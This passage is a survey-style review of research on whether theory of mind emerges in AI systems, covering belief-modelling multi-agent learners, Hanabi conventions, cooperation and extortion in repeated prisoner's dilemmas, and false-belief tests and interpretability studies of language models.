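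Labash and colleagues called their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking because it appeared only after thousands of episodes of the same task. The chimpanzees were not trained on their task.

### Beliefs about a partner's beliefs

An agent that acts may also need to consider what its partner believes about it. Yuan, Fu and colleagues built this reasoning into pairs of cooperating agents in *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021, first presented at a workshop in 2019). In their kitchen game, a chef and an assistant take turns adding ingredients to a dish. Both see four recipes, but only the chef knows which one they are making, and a single wrong ingredient loses the game.

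The assistant begins with equal belief in every recipe and updates this belief whenever the chef acts:

new belief in ω ∝ π̂(a | s, ω) × old belief in ω

Here ω is a possible private state of the partner, a recipe the chef might have in mind. The term π̂(a | s, ω) is the assistant's estimate of the probability that a chef with that recipe in mind would take action a in the visible situation s. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

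In one of Yuan and colleagues' example games, the target dish consists of ingredients 2, 3, 6, 7 and 7. Suppose the assistant expects the chef to be equally likely to start with any item in the target recipe. If the chef picks 6, two recipes remain possible. The chef would make this choice with probability 1/4 if the recipe were the other one, which has four items, and 1/5 if it were the target, which has five. The assistant therefore gives the target dish a probability of 0.20 / (0.25 + 0.20), or 44%. If the chef picks 3, which appears in no other recipe, the assistant can be certain of the target.

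To see why 3 is the better choice, the chef has to anticipate how the assistant will interpret it. Each agent therefore learns a function that updates its estimate of what its partner believes about it, based on its own action and the visible situation. The agent uses this estimate to calculate the value of an action. Yuan and colleagues modelled only this one level of nesting, which avoids the extra computation needed for the deeper recursion in interactive POMDPs.

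The agents had a great deal of help, despite the word "emergence" in the paper's title. Yuan and colleagues wrote the Bayesian update into the program. After each training game, the agents revealed their private states, which served as labels for learning how a partner behaves. They also shared simplified versions of their beliefs, which served as labels for learning what a partner believes. During testing, they could rely only on each other's actions. But nobody specified the convention a pair would use, such as starting with an ingredient that reveals the recipe.

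In the other game, two agents with private calendars of eight time slots had to find a time to meet. They could name periods when they were busy, propose a slot or say that no slot worked. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with several others, including BAD, in which one controller directs both agents, and COMA, in which a shared evaluator judges both agents' actions during training. They also swapped partners between separately trained pairs. The table gives the percentage of games that the agents solved.

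| Method | Kitchen, usual partner | Kitchen, new partner | Calendar, usual partner | Calendar, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 95.2 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 70.3 |
| Same method without the estimate of the partner's belief | Not reported | 88.0 | Not reported | 61.2 |
| BAD | 95.5 | 38.0 | 78.3 | 46.9 |
| COMA | 90.0 | 43.9 | 94.9 | 52.3 |

With their usual partners, the agents did slightly worse than BAD in the kitchen game and COMA in the calendar game, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Agents that could send each other messages while playing solved every kitchen game, since they had nothing left to infer.

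Yuan and colleagues' method showed its advantage over BAD and COMA when agents were given new partners. BAD and COMA pairs had apparently settled on codes that an outsider couldn't follow. But estimating the partner's belief accounts for only part of the advantage, about five percentage points in the kitchen and nine in the calendar game, and most of the kitchen lead remained without it. The test was also fairly easy, because the new partner had learned by the same method.

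### A reward for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the prediction of beliefs into a source of reward. Each agent received a bonus that depended on how well it predicted what the others believed:

total reward = task reward − λ × average error in predicting the others' beliefs

The number λ sets how much the bonus counts. An agent could raise its reward by predicting the others' beliefs better or by seeking out situations where those beliefs were easier to predict.

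Oguntola and colleagues designed the network so that its beliefs would tend to affect its actions. Before choosing an action, the network had to output its own beliefs about the world in a dedicated layer, which they trained to match the facts. A second channel carried the remaining information, and a penalty discouraged it from duplicating the beliefs. Without the penalty, the network could have learned to act on the second channel alone.

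The experiment used a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two green agents do well if one of them stays close to the target while a red opponent stays away from it. The green agents can sense how far they are from the target, while the red agent has to guess from their movements which landmark is the target.

When the green agents received the bonus, their average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76, and the red agent's fell from −15.2 to −17.8. When the red agent received it instead, its reward rose to −14.0 and the green agents' fell to 1.64. Green agents with the bonus sometimes swapped landmarks mid-episode, and a red agent with the bonus headed for a landmark more decisively.

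These results, which Oguntola and colleagues call preliminary, come from five training runs in a single simple game. The experiment also had no comparison group rewarded for predicting the other agents' movements, so it can't show that the benefit came from predicting beliefs in particular. Any incentive to pay attention to the other agents might have helped as much.

Yuan's and Oguntola's teams both took their training signals directly from the other agents' internal states, so Cuzzolin's objection to mental-state labels applies to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected the same problem with their own belief labels, and suggested that a system might use its access to its own mental states instead. Researchers have since trained language models to form useful beliefs about others without such labels. The small-network experiments show that small networks can learn to predict beliefs in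 a small world when researchers supply those beliefs during training, but leave open whether the networks would learn to do so without that help.

### Cues or mental states

It is also unclear whether the networks learned about minds at all. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the Gap* that many successes of this kind could rest on shortcuts. Training rewards a network for right answers, whatever the method, and no known task can be solved only with theory of mind. The Sally-Anne test checks for an ability that children developed elsewhere, but a network trained on the test may learn only how to pass it.

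Aru and colleagues apply the argument to ToMnet, which may have used positions and distances, and to the perspective-taking agent that three of them helped build. They describe these as potential shortcuts and say they have not shown that any network used them. They also point out that adults use shortcuts to read minds when busy with something else.

The objection is hard to settle in these worlds because they are so simple. Labash and colleagues' grid had no obstacles, so whether the dominant agent saw the food depended only on their positions and the direction the agent faced. A geometric rule would therefore give the same answers as an understanding of what the other agent sees, unless the experimenters put up a screen, as in the original chimpanzee study. Similarly, in ToMnet's grid, whether an agent noticed a swap depended only on distance.

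Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin take the criticism further in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Their own variant, ToMnet-N, also predicted agents' paths accurately in a false-belief test. They attribute this accuracy to pattern recognition, helped by training data about 10% of which was false-belief scenarios. This explanation fits the original ToMnet less well, since that network produced the same pattern of results without having seen any swaps. ToMnet-N also lacked the mental state net, the part designed to track what an agent had experienced in the current episode, so its limitations may not apply to the original.

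Oguntola and colleagues train the network to predict beliefs and then use those predictions to solve the task, rather than setting a task and hoping that theory of mind will develop. They present this design as a response to Aru and colleagues. It makes it much clearer what the network represents, but a network can learn to predict belief labels from superficial cues, just as it can learn to solve a task from them.

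Better evidence would come from questions that the training never covered. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a small network that learned to answer first-order belief questions almost perfectly and was then tested on second- and third-order ones without further training. Its accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% on second-order questions and from 46% to 69% on third-order ones, depending on the set-up. These scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing among three containers. However, a network that treated every question as a first-order one would also beat chance if the first-order and higher-order answers often coincided.

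Aru and colleagues recommend using probes to find the components of a network that seem to represent another agent's mental state, then removing them. If the network can still do the task, it was probably using a shortcut or didn't need those components.

Researchers have begun to do this kind of work on much larger systems. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) traces success on false-belief stories to reusable parts, including one that detects when a character's belief has diverged from the world. That part also detects mismatches that don't involve minds. This suggests that "shortcut or theory of mind" may be too crude a choice, since a network could track beliefs correctly with machinery it also uses for other things.

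Aru and colleagues also recommend replacing single-task training with open-ended worlds where agents have to cooperate and compete with many others, as children do. They doubt this would be enough without some built-in biases, such as the attention newborns pay to faces, and probably language as well.

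## Populations of small agents trained without instruction to model each other

Small networks that learn by playing games with each other offer the cleanest test of whether theory of mind can emerge from interaction. They start from random weights, are not trained on text, and are rewarded only for how well they play. If such a network ends up with a model of its co-players, it must have learned that model by playing with them.

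The food-seeking agent of Labash and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions, because nobody told it what its dominant rival could see. But its reward depended directly on the rival's field of view, so it couldn't do well without tracking what the rival could see. The rival also stood still and learned nothing. In a population, the co-players learn too, so their behaviour keeps changing.

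### Why self-play produces private codes

Self-play is the simplest way to give an agent co-players that learn. In cooperative games, it often produces agents that play very well together but poorly with anyone else.

Researchers often study this problem with the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team builds five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a few shared tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies all of a partner's cards that have a particular colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good players also consider why their partner gave this hint at this moment, which made Hanabi a popular benchmark for theory of mind.

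One pair of agents may come to use a hint to mean "play this card now", while another uses the same hint to mean "be careful with it". Both codes work, and self-play rewards the agents in a pair only for agreeing with each other, so chance events early in training can decide which code they adopt. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, Mirakhor (2026) tested such agents with partners they had not trained with. The table shows average scores in the two-player game.

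| Training method | With a copy of itself | With a separate run of the same method | With agents from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (ordinary self-play) | 23.9 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| SAD (ordinary self-play) | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 11.8 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 4.4 |
| BEACON | 24.2 | 24.2 | 13.5 |

Mirakhor also compared medium-level and expert agents from twelve separate training runs. The experts scored higher than the medium-level agents when paired with themselves (an average of 23.0 versus 17.9), but lower when paired with agents from other runs (1.8 versus 3.2).

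Other-Play and off-belief learning were designed to prevent private codes. Other-Play stops agents from relying on arbitrary distinctions, such as treating red cards differently from blue ones. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's moves as if they came from a fixed, known way of playing, so the moves can't acquire private meanings. Separate runs of off-belief learning produce agents that play almost identically, which explains why they score 23.8 together but only 4.4 with agents trained by other methods. A high score with an unfamiliar partner therefore doesn't prove that an agent has worked out what that partner is like.

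BEACON, Mirakhor's own method, sorts recorded games into styles of play, trains a specialist in each style, and then trains one agent to play with all the specialists. It did best with agents from other methods but still scored little more than half the maximum. Its "belief models" estimate which cards a player holds, not what its partner thinks.

Thirty people who had never played Hanabi averaged 17.5 points with BEACON, 17.0 with off-belief learning and 2.1 with SAD. The difference between BEACON and off-belief learning was not statistically significant. People can adapt to a partner over several games, so these scores don't show how much of the adapting the agents did.

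*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows how thoroughly a convention can replace a model of others. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and guess what the others will choose, and all four share a reward for correct guesses. Agents with a memory of past moves scored 9.97, close to the maximum. But agents that received no information about the game, not even their own past actions, scored 8.94 or more. They had settled on fixed patterns of action that made them easy to predict.

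When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and sight and memory made little difference. Even rewarding agents for correct predictions about their co-players had not made them model their co-players, because the agents could make one another predictable instead.

The same networks did learn to model others when they had no alternative. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, with each partner starting every game at a random point in its cycle. The partners couldn't join a convention, so the learners had to identify each cycle from what they saw. Agents with memory learned to do this, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed.

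Tessera and colleagues also found that in two-player Hanabi, networks without memory scored almost as well as networks with it. Success at Hanabi is therefore weak evidence that an agent builds a model of its partner during a game.

### A pool of unlabelled co-players

Convention helps less when agents have competing interests. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a version that lasts 100 rounds. Each player gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the cooperator loses one.

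An agent that cooperates loses one point and gives its co-player two, so defecting always scores higher within a single round. Over many rounds, cooperating can score higher, but only if the co-player responds to it. If the co-player reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating has to raise the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by more than 50 percentage points for the expected gain to exceed the one-point loss.

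Two agents with random weights don't respond to each other nearly that strongly, so their rewards push both towards defection. Once both always defect, neither gains by changing.

Weis and colleagues at Google put their learning agents in a mixed pool instead. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random for each game. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

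Always defecting would work well against most such co-players. If a co-player reacts only to the agent's last move, and its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are set at random, there is only a one in eight chance that it responds strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But an agent that can recognise these exceptions scores higher than one that always defects.

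The experiments used two learning algorithms with the same kind of small network, which has a memory of 128 numbers that it updates after each round:

- **Advantage actor-critic (A2C)** is a standard form of reinforcement learning. It makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network expected. The agent receives no training in predicting its co-player.
- **Predictive policy improvement (PPI)**, which Weis and colleagues introduced, trains the network to predict the whole record of a game, including both players' moves and the agent's rewards. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours the options that turn out better.

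PPI combines prediction and reward in a single rule:

chance of an action ∝ predicted chance × exp(β × estimated future reward)

The number β controls how strongly reward counts. Weis and colleagues set it to 0.01, so an option with an estimated advantage of ten points receives only about 10% more weight. After every 20,000 games, they retrained the network on all the games so far, so its next predictions included the slightly improved behaviour. These small changes accumulated over 30 repetitions.

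Agents trained in the mixed pool by either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learners.

### From LOLA to learning within a game

Earlier researchers had also got self-interested learners to cooperate, but only by building in the knowledge that co-players learn. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the best-known of these opponent-shaping methods. An ordinary learner adjusts its own weights, θ₁, to increase its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats its co-player's weights, θ₂, as given. A LOLA agent tries to increase

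V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the co-player is about to make for its own benefit. The agent can therefore choose its behaviour partly for what the co-player will learn from it.

Weis and colleagues point out that such methods need rigid assumptions about how the co-player learns. The assumptions are also inconsistent when two such agents meet, since each treats the other as a simple learner that doesn't try to influence how others learn.

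Later methods did not use the formula. They let a slowly changing "meta-learner" interact with a fast-changing "naive learner" over many of its updates and learn by trial and error how to influence it. However, the designers had to assign the roles.

In the mixed pool, each agent plays both roles. During a game, its weights stay fixed, but it acts like a naive learner because it changes its behaviour as it infers what its co-player is like. Between games, training slowly adjusts its weights, which can teach it to exploit the way other agents adapt.

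### How extortion leads to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents in separate stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against a varied pool of fixed strategies, then observed how it played against individual ones. The agent moved towards the best response within a single game, so training against a varied pool was enough to produce in-context inference.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for its co-player but keeps most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that this is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

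An extortioner might cooperate 75% of the time after its co-player has cooperated, and never after a defection. A co-player that always defects soon earns nothing. One that always cooperates earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 points a round, so cooperating is the better choice. The extortioner then earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point it would get if both always cooperated.

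The frozen agent was vulnerable to extortion because it responded to incentives, unlike an agent that always defects. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round from it. An A2C extortioner facing a frozen A2C agent earned about 1.25, but its play was irregular. Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complex strategy aimed at that specific network.

Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. If both rigidly followed the 75% rule, cooperation would soon disappear, because one would eventually defect and neither would forgive it. But these agents could still adapt, and each made cooperation worthwhile for the other. Both therefore cooperated more within a game, and training then reinforced the change. PPI agents ended up cooperating. A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues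 attribute to unstable training.

The mixed pool combines these stages. Games against fixed strategies keep rewarding agents for adapting, and as long as they adapt, other learners can influence them. Partway through training, both A2C and PPI agents tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, and cooperation then increased. The agents mostly defected when they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate.

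### Removing the pool, or adding labels

Weis and colleagues tested whether inference was necessary by removing the need for it. In one experiment, learners played only against another learner. In another, learners still faced the varied pool, but at the start of each game they received the co-player's full list of probabilities if it was a fixed strategy, or a marker if it was another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection.

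The agents given labels knew more about their co-players but cooperated less, so knowledge of the co-player can't be what produced cooperation in the mixed pool. The labels probably let an agent learn separate habits, as expected from the simple payoff model with colour-coded co-players. It can respond well to each fixed strategy and always defect against any co-player labelled as a learner. Other learners can't influence an agent that always defects.

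The experiment without the pool also changed PPI's initial training data. PPI's network normally began by learning from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but for this test Weis and colleagues replaced those games with random sequences of moves. For PPI, the effect of removing the pool therefore can't be fully separated from the effect of changing the initial data. A2C had no such initial training, and it also came to defect without the pool.

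### A model of a strategy, or of a mind?

The agents in the mixed pool have a simple form of functional theory of mind, because they work out how a co-player behaves and adapt to it. The experiments show that they infer a co-player's strategy, but not that they represent its beliefs. The fixed strategies have no beliefs to represent. Both players also see every move, so neither can be mistaken about what has happened in the way Sally is after she leaves the room.

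Trial and error could produce extortion, even though it looks more like mind-reading because it exploits the way another agent learns. The co-player's weights are frozen, so an extortioner can find out from its rewards how often it can defect before the co-player stops cooperating, and it doesn't need to represent why the co-player gives in.

Changing the payoffs between games would be a better test, because a learned pattern of moves would stop working, while an understanding of what the co-player wants would still work. Weis and colleagues used one game with one set of payoffs, and their fixed strategies all belonged to the same family, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

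The two algorithms also differ in how far the ability emerged without instruction. PPI's training explicitly rewards correct predictions of the co-player's next move, so its agents are taught to predict behaviour. A2C is the clearer case of emergence, since its agents started from random weights, received only points from the game, and still developed in-context inference. However, the designers chose a pool of co-players that rewarded inference, and they fixed the share of games against each kind.

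Cooperation is also a poor measure of how well agents understand each other. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes agents built to infer a co-player's intentions in games where an action can go wrong by accident. Against a tit-for-tat player, which copies the other player's last move, the effects of an accident soon passed. When two of the inferring agents met, one could mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other then correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate and struck back, and cooperation collapsed. More accurate inference made this cycle of retaliation more likely to continue.

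### Looking for the co-player inside the network

Weis and colleagues studied behaviour and did not examine what their networks represented. Other researchers have examined the networks of agents trained only to do well at a task. In an early example, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg (2018) trained a population of agents on a video-game version of capture the flag. The agents won more often than strong human players, and their networks encoded high-level knowledge of the game, though knowing the state of a game is different from knowing what another player intends.

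In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested for intentions more directly. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. A probe of one agent's first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The same kind of probe was less accurate on the network's raw input, so the network had made the information easier to extract. However, the input already included the agents' positions, and heading for the landmark it is best placed to reach is a fairly simple intention for an agent to have.

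Matiisen and colleagues got that result by shuffling the agents' order in every game during training. Without shuffling, each agent developed a favourite landmark, like a private code in Hanabi. In one run, the third agent went to its favourite in 99% of successful games. When the researchers replaced its two partners with agents that always went to fixed landmarks, the team succeeded 78% of the time if the favourite was free and at most 5% of the time if it wasn't. Shuffling largely removed this weakness because an agent could no longer rely on a particular partner going to a particular place.

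Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found representations of a partner's abilities in agents trained to play the cooking game Overcooked. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the learning agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. The agent was rewarded for cooking and delivering soup, not for modelling its partner, and its network had no component designed for that purpose.

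The agent learned to give new partners the job they were faster at. When a partner's strengths were reversed halfway through a game, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work. Probes could decode partners' speeds from the network's memory, and the probes became more accurate as the agent gained experience with a partner.

The probes were most accurate on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign those partners' jobs. Accuracy was much lower for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't influence them, lower even than for agents that had trained with a single partner. So variety alone wasn't enough, and the probes recovered the information best when the agent could use it to make a decision.

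The single-partner result also calls for caution in interpreting probes, because those agents' networks carried some information about partners' speed even though the agents had no reason during training to distinguish fast partners from slow ones. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the representations to test whether the agents' decisions depended on them. The agents' partners also had fixed weights, and a partner's speed is an ability rather than a belief.

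Two other studies did interfere with the agents' networks. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared mice with small AI agents that had to coordinate the timing of their actions to earn a reward. Both learned to wait for their partners, and information about the partner became more important in the AI networks as coordination improved, according to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*. When the researchers disrupted the units associated with cooperation, the agents' performance fell sharply.

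The same laboratory had earlier found shared patterns of activity in interacting agents. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, these patterns reflected each agent's representation of what the other was doing, and disrupting them substantially reduced social behaviour. The agents therefore used information about their partners to act. But they might have managed such tasks just by tracking where a partner was and when it moved, without representing what the partner believed.

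## Language models that were never taught: evidence from pretraining

Unlike the small agents in those games, a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before it interacts with a co-player. If learning to predict that writing produces theory of mind, later teaching or interaction may only reveal an ability the model already had.

### The dispute of 2023

In February 2023, Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models. He had given several models variations on the classic children's tests and concluded that the best one did about as well as nine-year-olds.

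The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered small details of the stories so that the right answer changed. In one kind of story, a person sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the model has to say what that person believes is inside. The label stops mattering if the container is transparent, or if the person filled it and wrote the label herself. Models that had passed the standard versions failed many of the altered ones. This suggested they had learned how such stories usually go rather than how people form beliefs.

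However, failing an odd version of a test doesn't prove that an ability is missing. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* points out that adults sometimes fail altered versions too. The same paper cites a starker result from 2025, when Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects. The program searched for stories that models get wrong, so its results are worst cases. On the stories it selected, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none.

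Comparisons with people became more favourable to the models. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) cites studies in which large commercial models matched older children in 2023 and adults in 2024. It also cites Sean Trott and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that exposure to language can teach part of what it takes to pass a false-belief task, but that people seem to draw on something more.

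### Where later models stand

The standard tests are no longer very difficult for language models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason step by step before they answer. Together they made one mistake on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories. They also handled most of Ullman's alterations, with two exceptions. One made the containers transparent, and the other placed the object on top of things instead of inside them, so a character returning to the room could see that it had moved. GPT-5 earned half marks on the transparent containers, and no other model scored anything on either alteration.

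The paper suggests that these two alterations are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, which is that it mistook an altered story for the standard test. It called one of the altered stories a "classic false belief task" and then gave the answer to the unaltered version. Ullman described this kind of error in much weaker models.

Games are a better test of whether models can use what they infer. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and models play 150 rounds of an inspection game. The player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would react to its choices. Some models also received a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making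 their own.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, told to predict first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the special prompt, earned about as much as people. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people.

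Sohail and colleagues say the prompt worked by improving the models' predictive reasoning. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini, whose payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than guessing. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more in this game, so the prompt may have helped partly by making play less repetitive.

Even the best models had gaps in theory of mind in 2026. In Rocca and colleagues' word-matching game, models failed most often because they lost track of who knew what, treating a fact that only they had been told as if their partner knew it too.

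### Checking a model during pretraining

None of these results shows what pretraining contributes, because they all come from fine-tuned models. Testing one model repeatedly as it learns is more informative. The developers of Olmo 2, a family of open models, made this possible by publishing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested these checkpoints on 192 short passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage breaks off in one of two ways: "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words:

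score = log₂ (P(garage) / P(fridge))

A positive score means the model favours the garage, which is right if David was out and wrong if he watched. This method suits models that have only been pretrained, which have difficulty with the question format itself, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Success required both a large model and a great deal of text. Olmo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved towards the end of the main stage of pretraining, while the smallest model did not improve with the same amount of text. Models of similar sizes from an older family, Pythia, were trained on about a tenth as much text, and all stayed at chance. The two families differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the amount of text was responsible, but the larger Olmo 2 models did improve as they processed more of it.

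The ability also appeared later than grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested Olmo 2 on the same passages and found that it had mastered a standard grammar test within the first 0.5% of its training text. It needed about 12.5% of the text to beat chance on false beliefs, and its scores kept fluctuating after that. Children need far less language than the models, which Rivière and colleagues estimate first beat chance only after orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

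One would expect models that reason about beliefs to understand the scene first. Rivière and colleagues tested this by asking where the object was at the start, where it was at the end and who had put it in each place. The 13-billion-parameter model generally answered these questions earlier in training and more accurately than questions about false beliefs.

But the model made strange mistakes about the scene. It could say that Marta had moved the wine, yet it favoured "garage" as the next word after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", even though she had just taken the wine out of the garage. When asked who had put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David, although David's beliefs were the ones it seemed to follow best. Anyone who works out David's belief by reasoning has to know that he put the wine there, so the model was probably getting some of its correct answers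 in another way.

### The effect of "thinks"

The results depended heavily on how the passage ended. Rivière and colleagues found that even the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beat chance on false beliefs only when the passage used "thinks". The table shows how often fully pretrained Olmo 2 models named the original location, recalculated from the accuracy scores of Kouwenhoven and colleagues. A model that followed David's belief perfectly would always name that location when he was away and never when he watched.

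| Parameters | "goes to get", David away | "goes to get", David watched | "thinks", David away | "thinks", David watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of false-belief passages with "thinks" right. People got 83% of false-belief passages right overall, so the model would have scored above human level on a test with only false-belief passages. But when David had watched the move, the model still incorrectly named the original location 81% of the time. It had mostly learned to complete sentences containing "thinks" with the object's original location.

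Such a rule is easy to pick up from ordinary writing. A writer who is sure the wine is in the garage says David *knows* it is there, and tends to use *thinks* when David may be wrong. Trott and colleagues report that the choice of verb affects people's answers in a similar way.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed the influence of the word "thinks" by changing the internal activity of a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how this activity differed, on average, between matched passages with and without the word, then added that difference while the model processed passages without it. The model then did better when the character had been away and worse when he had watched. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

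The results without "thinks", in the left half of the table, are more encouraging. The 32-billion-parameter model named the original location 83% of the time if David was away and 25% if he watched. The model must have responded to whether David saw the move, because a preference for one location can't produce this 58-percentage-point gap. The gap was 44 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and almost zero in the two smaller ones.

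Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation too, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched Olmo 2's training data and found none of the test passages in it. They did not rule out that the model had learned the general plot, which people often retell online. No one set out to teach these models about false beliefs, but their training text probably contained many worked examples.

### Which parts do the work

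If pretraining produces a general understanding of minds, a model should use the same internal parts for different social tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for parts that models use for both theory of mind and pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints.

They first compared the scores of 48 models. Models that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on general language tests did.

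Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined the internal units of 20 of the models, using a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing brain activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during stories about, for example, outdated photographs. Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total, and measured the effect on performance. As a control, they switched off the same number of units that showed almost no difference.

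Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but did not clearly lower scores on general language tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared parts, and it is only suggestive because the effects specific to these units were small. On their statistical model's scale, removing the selected units lowered theory of mind by 0.25, only 0.06 more than removing the control units did. It lowered pragmatics by 0.30, or 0.07 more than the control. Most of each drop therefore also occurred when the control units were removed instead. The study also did not confirm that pragmatics suffered more than general language. Removing the units found with stories about what speakers intend, which should matter most for pragmatics, did not have the expected effect.

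Switching off the same units also impaired the models' ability to keep track of objects as they move or change, which suggests that the shared part may not be specifically social. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* gives stronger support for this reading. Its comparison cases were a photograph taken before something moved and a few lines of Python code. In Python, a second name for a list shows any changes made to that list, but a copy keeps the old values and can go out of date, as Sally's belief does.

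Largely the same components of Qwen2.5-14B detected the mismatch in belief stories, photograph stories and code. Components in later layers then retrieved the old or the new value. The experimenters inserted the "out of date" signal from each case into belief stories and measured how much it changed the model's preferred answer, using the model's scores for possible next words. The signal from photograph stories had an effect of 23.2, slightly more than the 20.9 for the signal from belief stories. The signal from code had an effect of 15.6.

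This makes the by-product route more plausible. Computer code, old maps and photographs all require a reader to keep an outdated record separate from the present facts, so a model could develop these components from many kinds of pretraining data besides stories about minds. Still, detecting that a belief is out of date is a small part of theory of mind, and the experiments did not cover desires, intentions or second-order beliefs. They also used fine-tuned models, so they can't show whether the components formed during pretraining.

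### Does GPT-4o have a theory?

Muchovej and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring a causal model that is coherent, abstract and consistent in both directions. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

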